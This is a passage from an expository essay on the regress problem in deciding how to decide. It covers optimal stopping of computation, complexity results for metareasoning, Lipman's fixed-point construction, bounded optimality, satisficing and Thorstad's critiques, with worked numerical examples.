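An agent can solve small problems of this kind by working backwards. In the case of the two numbers, stopping after both tests is worth $150 on average. After one test, the agent can stop with $100 or pay $10 to reach that $150, so it should continue, and its position is worth $140. Before any test, it can stop with $100 or pay $10 to reach the position worth $140, so it should run the first test even though the result will not change the odds.

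Hay and colleagues prove that under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. With even odds on the 500-digit number, an agent that pays $1 a step should expect to take at most 50 steps.

But on a particular occasion it may rightly take many more. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the agent considers it equally likely that another succeeds one third or two thirds of the time. Each simulation of the second option reduces the agent's utility by a small fixed amount. Each simulated failure cancels one success, so the agent's beliefs depend only on the difference between the number of successes and the number of failures. If the loss per simulation is small enough, the best policy is to continue while that difference is −1, 0 or 1. Successes and failures could alternate for any length of time, although the probability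 that they alternate forever is zero. An agent may therefore lose more utility by simulating than the decision is worth and still have good reason to continue, because it cannot recover the loss and, whenever successes and failures are equal, its beliefs are the same as when it started.

Other problems do have a fixed limit on the number of simulations. Suppose one option has a known value λ between 0 and 1, and the other succeeds with an unknown frequency, every frequency being equally likely. The best policy then performs at most λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3 simulations, where *c* is the utility deducted for each simulation. If λ is 0.5 and *c* is 0.001, the limit is 247. However, the time needed to compute this policy grows with the square of 1/*c*, so halving *c* roughly quadruples it. Hay and colleagues recommend computing the policy when *c* is high or the decision is critical.

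*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) drops the model's assumption that the world stays the same while the agent thinks. Its examples include a drone that must counteract gravity while it plans and a Mars rover choosing an action as a sandstorm approaches. A state in the paper's model consists of the state of the world and the exact configuration of the planning program, including the contents of its memory. At each step, the agent either does what its current plan recommends or thinks. If it thinks, the planning program executes one more instruction while the world continues to change.

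Lin proves that solving this larger problem is at most polynomially harder than running the planning program to the end, which means roughly that the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the original work. However, the proof constructs the larger problem by first running the planning program until it halts. By then the agent has a finished plan and no longer needs to know whether finishing it was worthwhile. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the program will behave. Even polynomial extra work takes time, so the agent has to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which restarts the regress of deciding how to decide.

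Lin therefore returned to a version of the single-step assumption. The agent estimates the benefit of thinking for one more step, assuming it will do no more thinking after that. It repeats the estimate at every step, so it can still think for a long time. In simulations, the resulting methods performed well despite this shortsightedness, especially on problems where good metareasoning could help most.

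### Problems that resist exact solution

Lin's agent only decides whether to continue a single line of thought. An agent that can choose what to think about faces a harder task, because the number of possible sequences can grow exponentially with the number of computations available. Conitzer and Sandholm studied three such tasks and found an obstacle in each.

An agent may have to divide its thinking time among several problems. For example, a newspaper company might have until 5 a.m. to improve the routes of its delivery trucks in three cities. It starts with a workable route for each fleet, and a program can improve any of them if it runs for long enough. With five hours, the company does best to spend three on one city and two on another, saving 2.5 units of cost. An extra hour can change the whole plan, because with six hours the company should spend them all on the third city, where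 it saves 4.

Conitzer and Sandholm show that this problem is *NP-complete*, even if the company knows exactly how much any amount of computing time will save. Anyone can check a proposed schedule quickly, but a fast method for always finding the best one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. One of these is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The proof turns each item into a problem on which computing saves nothing at first and then begins to save money. This initial delay makes scheduling hard. If each additional minute on a problem saved less than the one before, the company could find the best schedule efficiently.

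Another task is deciding which options to investigate. A robot can dig for gold at one site, silver at a second or copper at a third, or not dig. It has five units of time for testing. The silver test takes three, and the other tests take two each. The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold next, since copper is worth less than silver and could no longer change its choice. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. Even choosing which site to test first is *NP-hard* in general, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. It is still NP-hard when the robot can test each option only once and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

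The last is identifying the state of the world, as the robot at the gap has to do. This is NP-hard even when the true state determines the answer to every test. When chance also affects the answers, it is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Conitzer and Sandholm considered this their most significant result. They did not offer it as an argument against metareasoning, since a hardness result concerns the worst cases, and there may still be methods that are usually fast or approximately right. But the result does mean an agent cannot count on computing the policy that type II rationality requires.

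### Whether the cost of thinking can be optimized away

Savage suspected that amending decision theory to allow for the cost of thinking might lead to paradox. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) raise a similar concern about metareasoning in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. A perfectly rational agent chooses the policy π with the highest utility *U*(π). If finding that policy takes too much computation, a metareasoning agent instead maximizes *U*(π) − *C*(π), where *C*(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. But if we define this difference as a new utility *U*′(π), maximizing it is another problem for a perfectly rational agent, and solving it has costs that *C* leaves out. This leads to the same regress, with each problem typically harder than the last.

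Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can never take full account of its own resources for deliberation. In their alternative, the agent tries to maximize *U* without weighing the resources that thinking uses. When something interrupts it, at a moment it could not foresee, it acts on the best policy it has found. To an outside observer, it looks as if the agent had traded utility against those resources.

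Like Lipman's theory of impossible worlds, this avoids the regress by making the trade-off part of an observer's description, but an agent that can choose when to stop still has to make that choice. The same issue arises with the proposed algorithm, in which the agent draws options at random and accepts the first that passes a quality test. A single parameter determines how demanding the test is, and a more demanding test takes longer to satisfy. If the agent sets that parameter by comparing the expected improvement with the expected effort, it is again metareasoning.

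The objection refutes the claim that metareasoning makes a bounded agent optimal. Russell and Subramanian agree that full type II rationality is seldom useful, because choosing computations is often harder than solving the original problem. They prefer to look for the program that would serve the agent best over its whole life, an approach they call *bounded optimality*. But an estimate can be useful without being optimal, and Ortega and colleagues accept that agents may still use metareasoning. The agent with the 500-digit number can quickly compare a $20 test with a $50 benefit, without asking whether the comparison was worth making. If its tests sometimes cost $20 and sometimes $80, the comparison will save it a good deal of money.

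Experiments with Go support this reply. Go programs of the time commonly simulated thousands of games before each move and used a rule called UCT to decide which moves to simulate. UCT comes from the study of *bandit problems*, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and loses money on the bad ones. Hay and colleagues argued that the rule did not suit the task. A simulated loss takes no more computing time than a simulated win, so a program has less reason to avoid simulating moves that look poor than a gambler has to avoid bad machines. Rules for bandit problems also don't specify when to stop.

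Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose which first moves to simulate by estimating the value of information, and kept UCT for the rest of each simulated game. The program stopped simulating when no further simulation seemed worth the computation, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations available per move, this version won 64% of its games against the UCT version. The advantage was smaller when the players had many more or many fewer simulations. Hay and colleagues did not use Pachi's strongest engine, so the result compares two ways of allocating simulations and does not show how the best Go programs would have fared.

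This program and the one that played Othello both used formulas that their designers had derived in advance and written into the code. Neither contained a theory of thinking that it could examine, so in Batali's terms they embodied a theory without representing it. A policy learned from experience, like the one Griffiths and Lieder's method produces, may be even further from an explicit theory, since it can match the theory's recommendations without anyone having written them in.

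Many programs that automate machine learning search for a good learning algorithm and good settings for a given set of data. In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) describe one, ML-Plan, that decides when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the best ones. Another, auto-sklearn, begins with candidates that did well on earlier data. Both control their own search, but Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that existing tools do so in a provably optimal way, partly because their designers did not explicitly frame the task as metareasoning.

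The game-playing programs also relied on people to set the penalty for time spent thinking. Russell adjusted this penalty until his program played at least as well as its opponent. Hay and colleagues found a good stopping threshold by playing calibration games. They explain that in Go, running a simulation now leaves one fewer for a later position, and they were unsure whether anyone could accurately estimate the value of that lost simulation. An agent that meets the 500-digit number only once has no series of games to learn from. If it has to work out what its time is worth, it also has to decide how long to spend doing so.

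## Describing the whole choice, including every way of deciding

An agent that weighs computations against the resources they use needs a list of the computations it could perform. But it can also look for computations that are not on the list, or try to find out how many resources the listed ones would use. A complete description of its choice would have to contain every action, every way of choosing among the actions, every way of choosing among those ways, and so on. In a 1991 paper, Lipman proved that such a description exists under fairly weak assumptions, although the modeller may have to go beyond all the finite levels to reach it.

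### Adding options and uncertainty in turn

He builds the description by alternating between listing what the agent is uncertain about and listing the procedures that could reduce that uncertainty. For the choice between $100 and the prize that depends on a 500-digit number, the construction starts like this:

1. The set *D*₀ contains the two actions. The agent doesn't know what the prize is worth, and a set of states *S*₀ represents this uncertainty. In some of these states the number is prime and in others it isn't.
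2. The set *D*₁ contains every procedure that uses computations about *S*₀ to choose an action, such as running a primality test and taking the prize if the number is not prime. It also contains the two actions, as procedures with no computation in them.
3. A new set of states, *S*₁, represents the agent's uncertainty about these procedures, such as how long a test would take.
4. The set *D*₂ contains every procedure that uses computations about *S*₀ and *S*₁ together, such as timing a calculator on a shorter number before deciding whether to rely on it.

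A computation in this model is a function that assigns a "word" to each state, where a word can be any output, such as a number or a sentence. When the agent performs a computation, it sees the word for the true state and can rule out every state with a different word. A procedure begins with an action or a computation. If it begins with a computation, it specifies the next step for each possible output, which may be an action or another computation. Some procedures never reach an action. Lipman allows these because no general method can identify every computation that runs forever, and he thought a modeller shouldn't assume that the agent can.

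The agent also assigns a utility to each option in each state, taking into account the resources the computations use. These utilities represent its gut feeling before it has done any thinking, so they have to meet very few conditions. The main one is that adding options must not change how the agent regards the options it already had.

A *fixed point* is something that an operation leaves unchanged. Here it is a set of options that already contains every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options in the set. A logically omniscient agent has a fixed point from the start, because it has no such uncertainty to reduce. So does an agent that cannot compute at all. Finding a fixed point is harder for an agent that is uncertain and can reduce its uncertainty.

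### Limiting a single computation

Lipman argues that there would be no fixed point if every function from states to words counted as a computation, because any set has more subsets than members. A set of three things has eight subsets, for example, and Cantor proved that infinite sets also have more subsets than members.

Suppose that *D* is a fixed point and that the states in *S* capture all the agent's uncertainty about *D*. For every subset of *S*, some function returns "yes" for the states in that subset and "no" for the others. So there are at least as many computations as subsets of *S*, and each gives a different procedure in *D*. *D* therefore has more members than *S*, and he takes this to show that *S* cannot capture everything the agent might be uncertain about.

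Counting alone doesn't quite prove this, since a few states can describe the uncertainty about many options. One coin toss can settle a thousand bets. But the modeller also assumes that new options always bring some new uncertainty, and this completes the proof. However many sets of states the modeller has collected, some function depends on all of them and wasn't included at any earlier stage, so the set of options never stops growing.

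Lipman's remedy is to require every computation to use information from at most *k* levels. A computation uses information from a level if changing the state at that level alone can change the output. Since *k* can be a very large infinite number, this rules out little. He adds that one could drop *k* and require only that the levels each computation uses form a set, but the fixed point might then be too large to be a set.

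### Why the finite levels fall short

Even with this limit in place, the options from all the finite levels, taken together, are usually not a fixed point. Every option in this collection belongs to some finite level, so *S*₀, *S*₁, *S*₂ and the rest cover all the uncertainty about it. But the collection usually leaves out some of the procedures for reducing that uncertainty.

Lipman shows this with a procedure he calls *d*\*, which performs a computation about *S*₀, then one that needs *S*₁, then one that needs *S*₂, and so on through every finite level. It is not in *D*₁, because it uses *S*₁, and it is not in *D*₂, because it uses *S*₂. The same reasoning rules out every other finite level. At each of those levels, the agent can investigate only the levels below, not the whole sequence.

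A limit on the number of steps would exclude *d*\*, which never chooses an action, but some of the remaining procedures might still not belong to any finite level. Suppose a computation can output any whole number. A procedure could run it and, if the output is *n*, run one more computation that needs *Sₙ* before acting. This procedure never runs more than two computations, but no finite level contains it because the level it might need has no upper limit.

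The procedure *d*\* can add something new even though procedures in the collection approximate it. The agent could follow *d*\* for a million steps and then take the $100, and that shortened version belongs to a finite level. But the agent's utility for *d*\* need not be the limit of its utilities for the shortened versions. It might value each of them at close to $100 and *d*\* itself at nothing, because someone who computes forever never collects any money. The finite levels do suffice in a similar construction by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, who in 1985 described what players believe about each other's beliefs, what they believe about those beliefs, and so on. In their construction, the probability of anything that involves every level is the limit of probabilities at finite levels.

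### Continuing past the finite levels

To include *d*\*, the modeller has to continue past the finite levels. *Ordinals* extend the counting numbers with ω, which comes after all the finite numbers, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω, without end. Level ω contains everything from the finite levels. Level ω + 1 contains every procedure that uses computations about *S*₀, *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on, including *d*\*. These procedures bring new uncertainty, which leads to level ω + 2. Ordinals such as ω and ω + ω, which have no immediate predecessor, are *limit ordinals*. At each of these, the modeller collects everything from the levels below.

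Continuing past ω doesn't by itself solve the problem. At ω + ω, a procedure can draw on levels ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on, and it will be missing from the collection just as *d*\* was missing at ω. Whether the problem recurs at a limit ordinal depends on the ordinal's *cofinality*, which is the length of the shortest increasing sequence of smaller ordinals that eventually passes every smaller ordinal. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … does this for ω, and ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3, … does it for ω + ω, so both have cofinality ω. For ω₁, the first ordinal with uncountably many ordinals below it, no sequence of smaller ordinals as short as the counting numbers does this, and the cofinality is ω₁ itself.

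A *history* of a procedure is a possible record of the computations performed so far and their outputs. Theorem 1 in Lipman gives the condition for a limit ordinal α to end the construction:

The set of options at α is a fixed point if and only if the cofinality of α is greater than both *k* and the number of histories of any procedure that uses computations about the levels below α.

A procedure performs at most one computation for each of its histories, and each computation uses at most *k* levels. If the cofinality of α exceeds both the number of histories and *k*, all the levels that the procedure uses lie below some ordinal smaller than α, so the procedure is already in the collection. Otherwise, one can construct a procedure like *d*\* whose computations use levels with no upper bound below α.

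Theorem 2 limits the number of histories. If the agent's language has *L* words, a single computation has at most *L* outputs and two in a row have at most *L*² combinations of outputs. The total number of histories is therefore at most

1 + *L* + *L*² + *L*³ + …

with one term for each finite length. If *L* is infinite, the sum follows the arithmetic of infinite sizes. Mathematicians know that for any size, some limit ordinal has a larger cofinality. The corollary is that a fixed point always exists.

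If the agent computes with English sentences or strings of 0s and 1s, for example, each procedure has at most countably many histories. If each computation also uses at most countably many levels, the construction ends at exactly ω₁.

The finite levels do suffice if every computation has finitely many possible outputs, every procedure has a limit on its number of steps, and *k* is finite. Each procedure then has finitely many histories and draws on finitely many levels, so it belongs to the level above the highest of these. An agent with a deadline has a limit on its steps if every computation takes at least some minimum time. But Lipman did not want to impose such a limit on every agent, since without a deadline there is typically time for one more computation. He also thought it far too strong to assume that new procedures eventually stop bringing new uncertainty, because that uncertainty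 represents the limits of the agent's rationality.

### Choosing from the complete set

The modeller, not the agent, constructs this sequence of levels to find the right set of options. Once that set is complete, it no longer matters which ordinal ended the construction. The agent then takes whichever option it perceives as best. If using the calculator looks best to the agent with the 500-digit number, it uses the calculator without considering level 2 or level ω.

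Lipman uses this fixed point to answer the objection that economists cannot explain imperfect choices by assuming a perfect choice of decision procedure. The objection had force because a model could leave out the agent's uncertainty about which procedure was best and its ways of reducing that uncertainty. A fixed point includes both. Lipman argues that one must then assume the agent chooses what it perceives as best, because only whim could explain any other choice. The agent may still be badly wrong, since the "optimal" procedure in this model is only the one that looks best to it. For example, it may waste an afternoon finding out that the calculator cannot handle 500 digits.

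The proof also doesn't show how to find the fixed point, or how to predict from the facts how an agent will perceive its options. Lipman gives the example of a player with 45,000 strategies, listed in rows. If the second strategy is always better than the first, the player will probably notice and avoid the first. If the better strategy is in row 20,000 instead, the player is more likely to overlook it and use the worse one. The game is mathematically the same in both cases, so its payoffs alone don't determine what the player perceives.

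Even with a complete set of options, the agent can't remove all of its uncertainty, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. A procedure uses information only from levels below the one where it first appears, and uncertainty about the procedure enters at that level. For example, the agent can test the calculator before relying on it, but it will then be unsure whether the test is worth the time.

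### A firm that keeps replacing its rule

Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser had published a different treatment of the regress in 1988, which Lipman discovered only after finishing his paper. Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000) uses a simple model adapted from that work to argue that optimizing can be irrational.

Mongin thinks an infinite regress can be acceptable, and he criticizes Ryle for assuming that any regress refutes a theory. Game theorists, for example, often assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on without end, and this is not absurd. Mongin calls a regress harmless if it converges and vicious if it never does. In the simplest case of convergence, every level beyond a certain point leads to the same decision.

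In his example, a firm decides how much to produce. The best output depends on the wage, so the firm pays programmers, at that same wage, to work out a rule that gives an output for each wage. At level 1, the firm picks the rule that yields the highest profit and ignores the cost of programming. At level 2, it subtracts the cost of each level 1 rule. But the choice at level 2 also has a cost, which the firm counts only at level 3, and at every level the firm leaves out the cost of choosing at that level.

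Mongin assumes that, other things equal, a rule costs more the more distinct decisions it contains. He shows that either the best rule at level 1 gives the same output at every wage, or the regress never converges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that profits before programming costs are as follows:

| Output | Profit at a low wage | Profit at a high wage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $50 | $10 |
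| 60 units | $40 | $20 |

Suppose also that a rule with two different outputs costs $5 and a rule with a single output costs $2. The regress then goes like this:

1. At level 1 the firm picks the rule "100 units if the wage is low, 60 if it is high".
2. At level 2 it subtracts the costs. If the wage is low, the level 1 rule earns $45 and "always 100" earns $48. If the wage is high, the level 1 rule earns $15 and "always 60" earns $18. So the firm now prefers "always 100" at a low wage and "always 60" at a high one.
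3. This policy contains two different decisions, so it costs more than a policy of using the same rule at every wage. At level 3 the firm replaces it for the same reason, and the replacements never end.

Mongin concludes that optimization is not *reflectively coherent* in such a case. The firm gets one answer if it optimizes only its production and another if it also optimizes its way of optimizing. The exception is a firm whose best rule is constant, but Thorstad points out that a procedure that leads to the same action whatever the circumstances is typically irrational, because it ignores the evidence.

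But the regress in this example is less damaging than it looks, because the firm makes 100 units at a low wage and 60 at a high one whichever level it stops at, even though the rules never settle. The saving at level 2 is also partly an illusion. The firm can pick "always 100" at a low wage only if it already knows that 100 units is best at that wage, which is what it was paying the programmers to find out. The model counts that expense only at the next level.

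Mongin's result depends on the wage affecting costs at every level, and he says the regress would change completely if it didn't. He offers an argument rather than an impossibility theorem, and thinks it succeeds only if defenders of optimization bear the burden of proof. The firm in his example never questions whether to optimize. His work with Walliser considers the harder case in which another method, such as satisficing, might replace optimization.

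His conclusion is compatible with Lipman's, because the set of options can stop growing even if an agent that evaluates one level at a time keeps changing its mind. An agent choosing from the complete set compares all the options at once, with their costs as it perceives them. But a complete set need not have a best member. If one more computation always improved the result a little, so that the options were worth $99, $99.50, $99.75 and so on, no option would be best. Lipman's theorems establish that the set exists but do not cover this case. Thorstad warns that unless someone can prove that such a problem has a solution, there may be nothing a bounded agent can rationally do.

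### Whether bounded agents face such a choice

Thorstad has a more basic objection. Each added level makes the problem look less like one that a bounded agent faces. The effort needed to solve the problem rises rapidly with each level, while the benefit of the added detail soon shrinks. He doubts that a description with uncountably many levels has much to do with the agent's situation.

Mongin replied to a similar objection, that people reason at only finitely many levels, by saying that infinitely many stages could fit into a finite period if each took very little time. The stages would have to become shorter without limit, which is impossible for an agent whose computations all take some minimum time. He has a better reply to economists who say that people optimize up to some level and no further. If costs are undefined beyond that level, the economist cannot claim that stopping there was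 optimal, because that depends on what going further would have cost.

The distinction between the modeller and the agent answers part of Thorstad's objection. An agent can face a problem without representing it in full, and Thorstad himself says that the levels describe the problem, not the agent's representation of it. But the distinction doesn't settle which options the agent has. No bounded agent could carry out every procedure in the complete set at ω₁, because some run forever and others might call for a computation from any finite level. The finiteness conditions would exclude these procedures, but the set could still include procedures at level 12 or level 1,000,000, whereas Thorstad thinks people probably face only the first few levels.

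The distinction between modeller and agent doesn't help an agent with an explicit theory, which has to be its own modeller. It would need to find its own fixed point, and the existence proof gives no method for finding one. Looking for more options might also change its view of the ones it already has. Lipman excludes such changes because the modeller, not the agent, adds the options. But while looking for a book of algorithms, an agent may read that calculators often fail on long numbers, and then it will trust its own calculator less.

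## Stopping at a finite level, and what makes it rational

An agent with an explicit theory can't wait for a complete list of its options, so it has to stop at some level. People usually stop after one or two levels. A version of the prime-number choice with invented prices shows why stopping there may be right.

### What another level is worth

If the number is equally likely to be prime or not, a reliable primality test raises the agent's average payoff from $100 to $150, so knowing the answer is worth $50. But suppose the agent thinks the test is equally likely to cost $20 or $80. The average cost is then $50, so the agent gains nothing on average by running the test without first learning its cost.

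If the agent learned the cost first, it would run the test at $20, for a gain of $30, and skip it at $80. Learning the cost is therefore worth $15. A quote for the test might have an uncertain price too, say $5 or $25 with even odds. If the agent learned that price first, it would buy the quote at $5, for a gain of $10, and skip it at $25. Learning the price of the quote is therefore worth $5.

Now suppose the agent can pay $3 to look up the price of the quote. Its best plan is to look it up, buy the quote if it costs $5, and run the test if the quote costs $20. This plan averages $102, only $2 more than taking the $100 immediately.

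From one level to the next, the gain fell from $50 to $15 to $5. It need not fall so fast, but in this structure it can never rise. Let *G* be what some piece of knowledge is worth and *C* its uncertain cost, and let E stand for the average over the possible costs. Then:

value of learning the cost first = E[max(*G* − *C*, 0)] − max(*G* − E[*C*], 0)

The first term is the agent's average gain if it knows the cost before deciding whether to pay, and the second is its gain if it has to decide without knowing the cost. Costs are never negative, so the first term is at most *G*, and learning the cost can't be worth more than the knowledge itself.

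Learning a test's cost before deciding whether to run it can be worth nearly as much as the test itself. If a test worth $50 is free 99 times in 100 and costs $5,000 the other time, its average cost is $50, but learning the cost first is worth $49.50. Gains that shrink this slowly could continue for a very large number of levels, but a minimum cost per inquiry ends them sooner. If every inquiry costs at least $1, each level is worth at least $1 less than the one below, so there is nothing left to gain fifty levels up.

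All this assumes that each level only reveals the cost of the one below. An agent that goes up a level may also find a better method, which can raise the gain. Learning the cost of the known test is worth $15, but discovering a test that costs $1 would be worth $49. The gain for this one choice cannot exceed $50, because even unlimited free thinking would only raise the average to $150. But a better test would also help with later choices, so it could be worth far more than $50 to an agent that expects many of them.

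### Who does the arithmetic

Working out such a plan also takes effort. If that effort costs the agent $3 and the plan gains it only $2, the agent loses by working it out. Finding that out beforehand would take effort too. The figures show that an agent in this position should stop after a few levels, but they don't show how an agent that hasn't worked them out could know this.

The agent could rely on the general result, which someone has to prove only once. It would still need a rough idea of the stakes and of the smallest loss from making an inquiry, and at some point it would have to apply the result without first calculating whether to do so.

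In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, the philosopher Hanti Lin starts from the fact that people in daily life stop at some finite point. He defines the problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop there. Someone may stop because they are tired, but tiredness doesn't justify stopping.

In the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide* (1991), the philosopher Holly Smith asks whether there is a regress problem. The answer depends on what one requires of a rational choice. If an agent had to decide how to make each decision before making it, no agent with limited time could ever act. A weaker requirement is that the agent's way of deciding was good, whether or not the agent chose it. An observer can then ask about higher levels indefinitely, without the agent having to do anything at those levels.

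Philosophers disagree about what would make a way of deciding good in this sense. On an *externalist* view, stopping can be rational because of facts the agent doesn't know, such as that further thought would have taken more time and effort than it was worth. This ends the regress at once, but it also counts agents as rational when they are merely lucky. For example, an agent that always takes the first option it reads about would be rational to stop whenever further thought happened not to be worthwhile. On an *internalist* view, the agent needs a reason for stopping that it can itself appreciate. This rules out luck, but the agent has to think to find that reason, and the regress may start again there.

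An agent may also stop too early because it never thought of the option it should have taken. Douven (2002), in *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, objects that Bayesian decision theory takes the agent's options as given, and so leaves out features of the situation that matter a great deal when evaluating its eventual decision. For example, two people might each rent the better of two flats, one after searching for a month and the other after glancing at a single page of listings. The standard theory treats these choices alike, although most people would judge them differently.

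Douven argues that an account can include such features and still be recognizably Bayesian. For instance, one might treat the search for options as another action, which takes time and effort and has an expected benefit. The agent can't assign utilities to flats it has never heard of, but it may know how often another page of listings has turned up a better one.

### Leaving the choice to a designer

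Someone else could do the arithmetic in advance. Russell and Subramanian argue that if one looks only at a single decision, it is hard to see how an agent that aims at the best sequence of computations could justify settling for a worse one. They therefore look at the program that produces all of the agent's decisions. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected utility in the environments the agent will meet:

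*l*ₒₚₜ = the program *l* that maximizes *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), out of all programs that machine *M* can run

Here *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the expected utility of what happens when *M* runs *l* in the set of environments **E**. This value already reflects the time the program takes. A chess program that finds brilliant moves but runs out of time will lose, so its value will be low.

In a small example, an agent has three rules for choosing an action. Each has a running time and a quality, which is the expected utility of the action it recommends.

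| Rule | Running time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

A deadline will arrive at some point in the next ten seconds, every moment being equally likely. When it arrives, the agent acts on the best rule it has finished. If it runs the three rules in order, the possibilities are:

1. The deadline arrives in the first two seconds. The agent has finished nothing and gets 0.
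2. It arrives between two and seven seconds, which has a probability of 0.5. The agent acts on rule 1, and this adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the average.
3. It arrives after seven seconds, which has a probability of 0.3. The agent acts on rule 2, and this adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Rule 3 would finish only after fourteen seconds, so it never helps. The sequence has a value of 0.25, the same as rule 2 by itself. Rule 3 by itself has a value of 0.21, and no other sequence does better than 0.25. The designer can therefore install only rule 2, and the agent will never consider how long to think.

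Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads each letter's address and sorts the letter into a bin before the next one arrives. The designer could choose from forty neural networks, and the slower ones read more accurately. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. The advantage increased when the letters arrived less regularly.

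This does end the regress for the agent. It also removes the worry that there may be no best option. A machine with a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them is best. A program is bounded-optimal because of how it would perform, so it can meet the standard even if the designer found it by accident.

But the designer has limited time too. She could spend it looking for a better program or for a better way to search, so she now faces the regress instead of the agent. Her position is easier because she can work before any deadline starts and her program will be used for every later decision. A year spent improving a mail sorter may be worthwhile if the program then sorts millions of letters. For programs like the one with three rules, Russell and Subramanian give efficient methods for finding the best sequence, although they expect true bounded optimality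 to be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs.

She can also settle for a program that is close to the best. They prove that if a learning method produces rules that are each within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time, and estimates each rule's quality to within 0.01, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the best one. For realistic learning methods, this holds only with high probability.

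A bounded-optimal agent doesn't need an explicit theory, since its designer can consult the theory for it, but an agent that revises its own program has no separate designer. Russell and Subramanian kept the learning method outside the agent, and point out that an agent with learning built in may have no stable best design. If its program is too small, the agent will have to keep rewriting the program as it goes out of date. A self-revising agent can aim at bounded optimality, but the definition doesn't specify how long the agent should search for an improvement before it acts.

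### Settling for good enough

Even the best program for a sorting office will send some letters to the wrong bin. The economist Frank Knight accepted in 1921 that when deliberation is not worthwhile, it is rational to be irrational. Thorstad thinks most philosophers will want to avoid this paradox. He compares three ways of avoiding it and asks whether each also solves the regress.

One way to justify stopping is to weaken the standard, so that a choice is rational if it is good enough. By this standard, the conference traveller who satisficed and booked a barely adequate hotel room would have chosen rationally. The standard also suits small purchases, such as choosing from a shelf of artisanal vinegars. The shopper can easily find a satisfactory bottle, and it seems excessive to require her to take half an hour to find the best one. The philosopher Jon Elster applied the idea to the regress.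 He thought that the agent should at some level decide to stop deliberating and act, and that satisficing is a fully rational way to do so.

However, the weaker standard also permits settling for less when doing so saves no effort. Michael Slote, who defended a satisficing standard for right action, imagines a woman selling her house for a price that satisfies her, although she could get more without extra delay or risk. Thorstad can't see how it could be rational to turn down free money, which she could at least give to charity. He adds that people often change their choice when someone shows them a better one. The traveller would probably want to change her booking, which would be odd if it had already met the standard.

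Satisficing doesn't solve the regress either, because the agent may have to deliberate about what aspiration level to set, in what order to examine its options, and how to adjust the level as it learns more. In the prime-number choice, an agent that is content with $90 takes the $100 immediately. One that insists on an expected $120 can accept neither the $100 nor the untested prize, so it runs the test even when the test costs $80, and ends up with $70 on average. Whether the agent stops at a sensible point depends on its aspiration level, which satisficing doesn't specify.

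Elster might reply that the agent starts with some aspiration level and doesn't have to choose it. The agent is then relying on a default, which needs a justification. Thorstad agrees that agents should make some decisions without any higher-level deliberation, but he objects that satisficing doesn't justify this, since nothing guarantees that an agent that stops deliberating will do satisfactorily.

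### Judging a choice by the procedure behind it

Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing, called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, the traveller's booking is rational because she searched in a sensible way. Thorstad calls this strategy of judging a choice by the process behind it "indirection", and regards it as orthodox among theorists of bounded rationality.

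Theorists have extended this idea to the regress. An agent with Lipman's complete set of options chooses the best one, and whatever follows from that option counts as rational. If the best option is to satisfice, it is rational to book whichever room that leads to and irrational to deliberate at any higher level.

Thorstad objects that this forces the same verdict on every level, and he uses a well-known puzzle to show why that is wrong. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many highly intelligent people answer 10 cents because they quickly replace "$1.00 more than the ball" with "$1.00" and subtract. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

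When psychologists compared trick puzzles with versions that contain no trap, they found that people take longer over the tricky ones and feel less sure of their answers. People who give the quick, wrong answer therefore seem to be aware that they could be mistaken, so the error may not come from a failure to monitor their own thinking. They may also have good reason to let the quick answer stand. To avoid ever accepting a bad shortcut, they would have to override every shortcut with an explicit calculation, which would waste a great deal of effort. A sensible policy accepts some bad shortcuts and rejects some good ones, and the quick answer to the puzzle may be one of the bad shortcuts it accepts.

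If so, people control their thinking rationally here but use a bad method and reach an irrational belief. Indirection rules out this combination, because it implies that the method is rational if the control is, and that the belief is rational if the method is. It even implies that it would be rational to bet that the ball costs 10 cents.

A defender could answer that a wrong belief need not be irrational, just as a doctor's reasonable diagnosis can turn out to be false. But the doctor lacks evidence, while anyone who attempts the puzzle has everything needed to solve it. The agent with the 500-digit number also has everything it needs, and it seems harsh to call that agent irrational for not finishing the arithmetic. Presumably the difference is that checking the price of the ball takes only a few seconds. But then the defender can question whether skipping such a short check was rational.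 If it was not, the puzzle would no longer separate the levels.

### Judging each level separately

Thorstad proposes applying the ordinary standard directly to each level. Booking a room is rational if no other room has a higher expected utility, and satisficing is rational if no other way of deciding has a higher expected utility. The time and effort spent thinking count in the second comparison but not in the first, so the traveller may have chosen the right way to search and still booked the wrong room.

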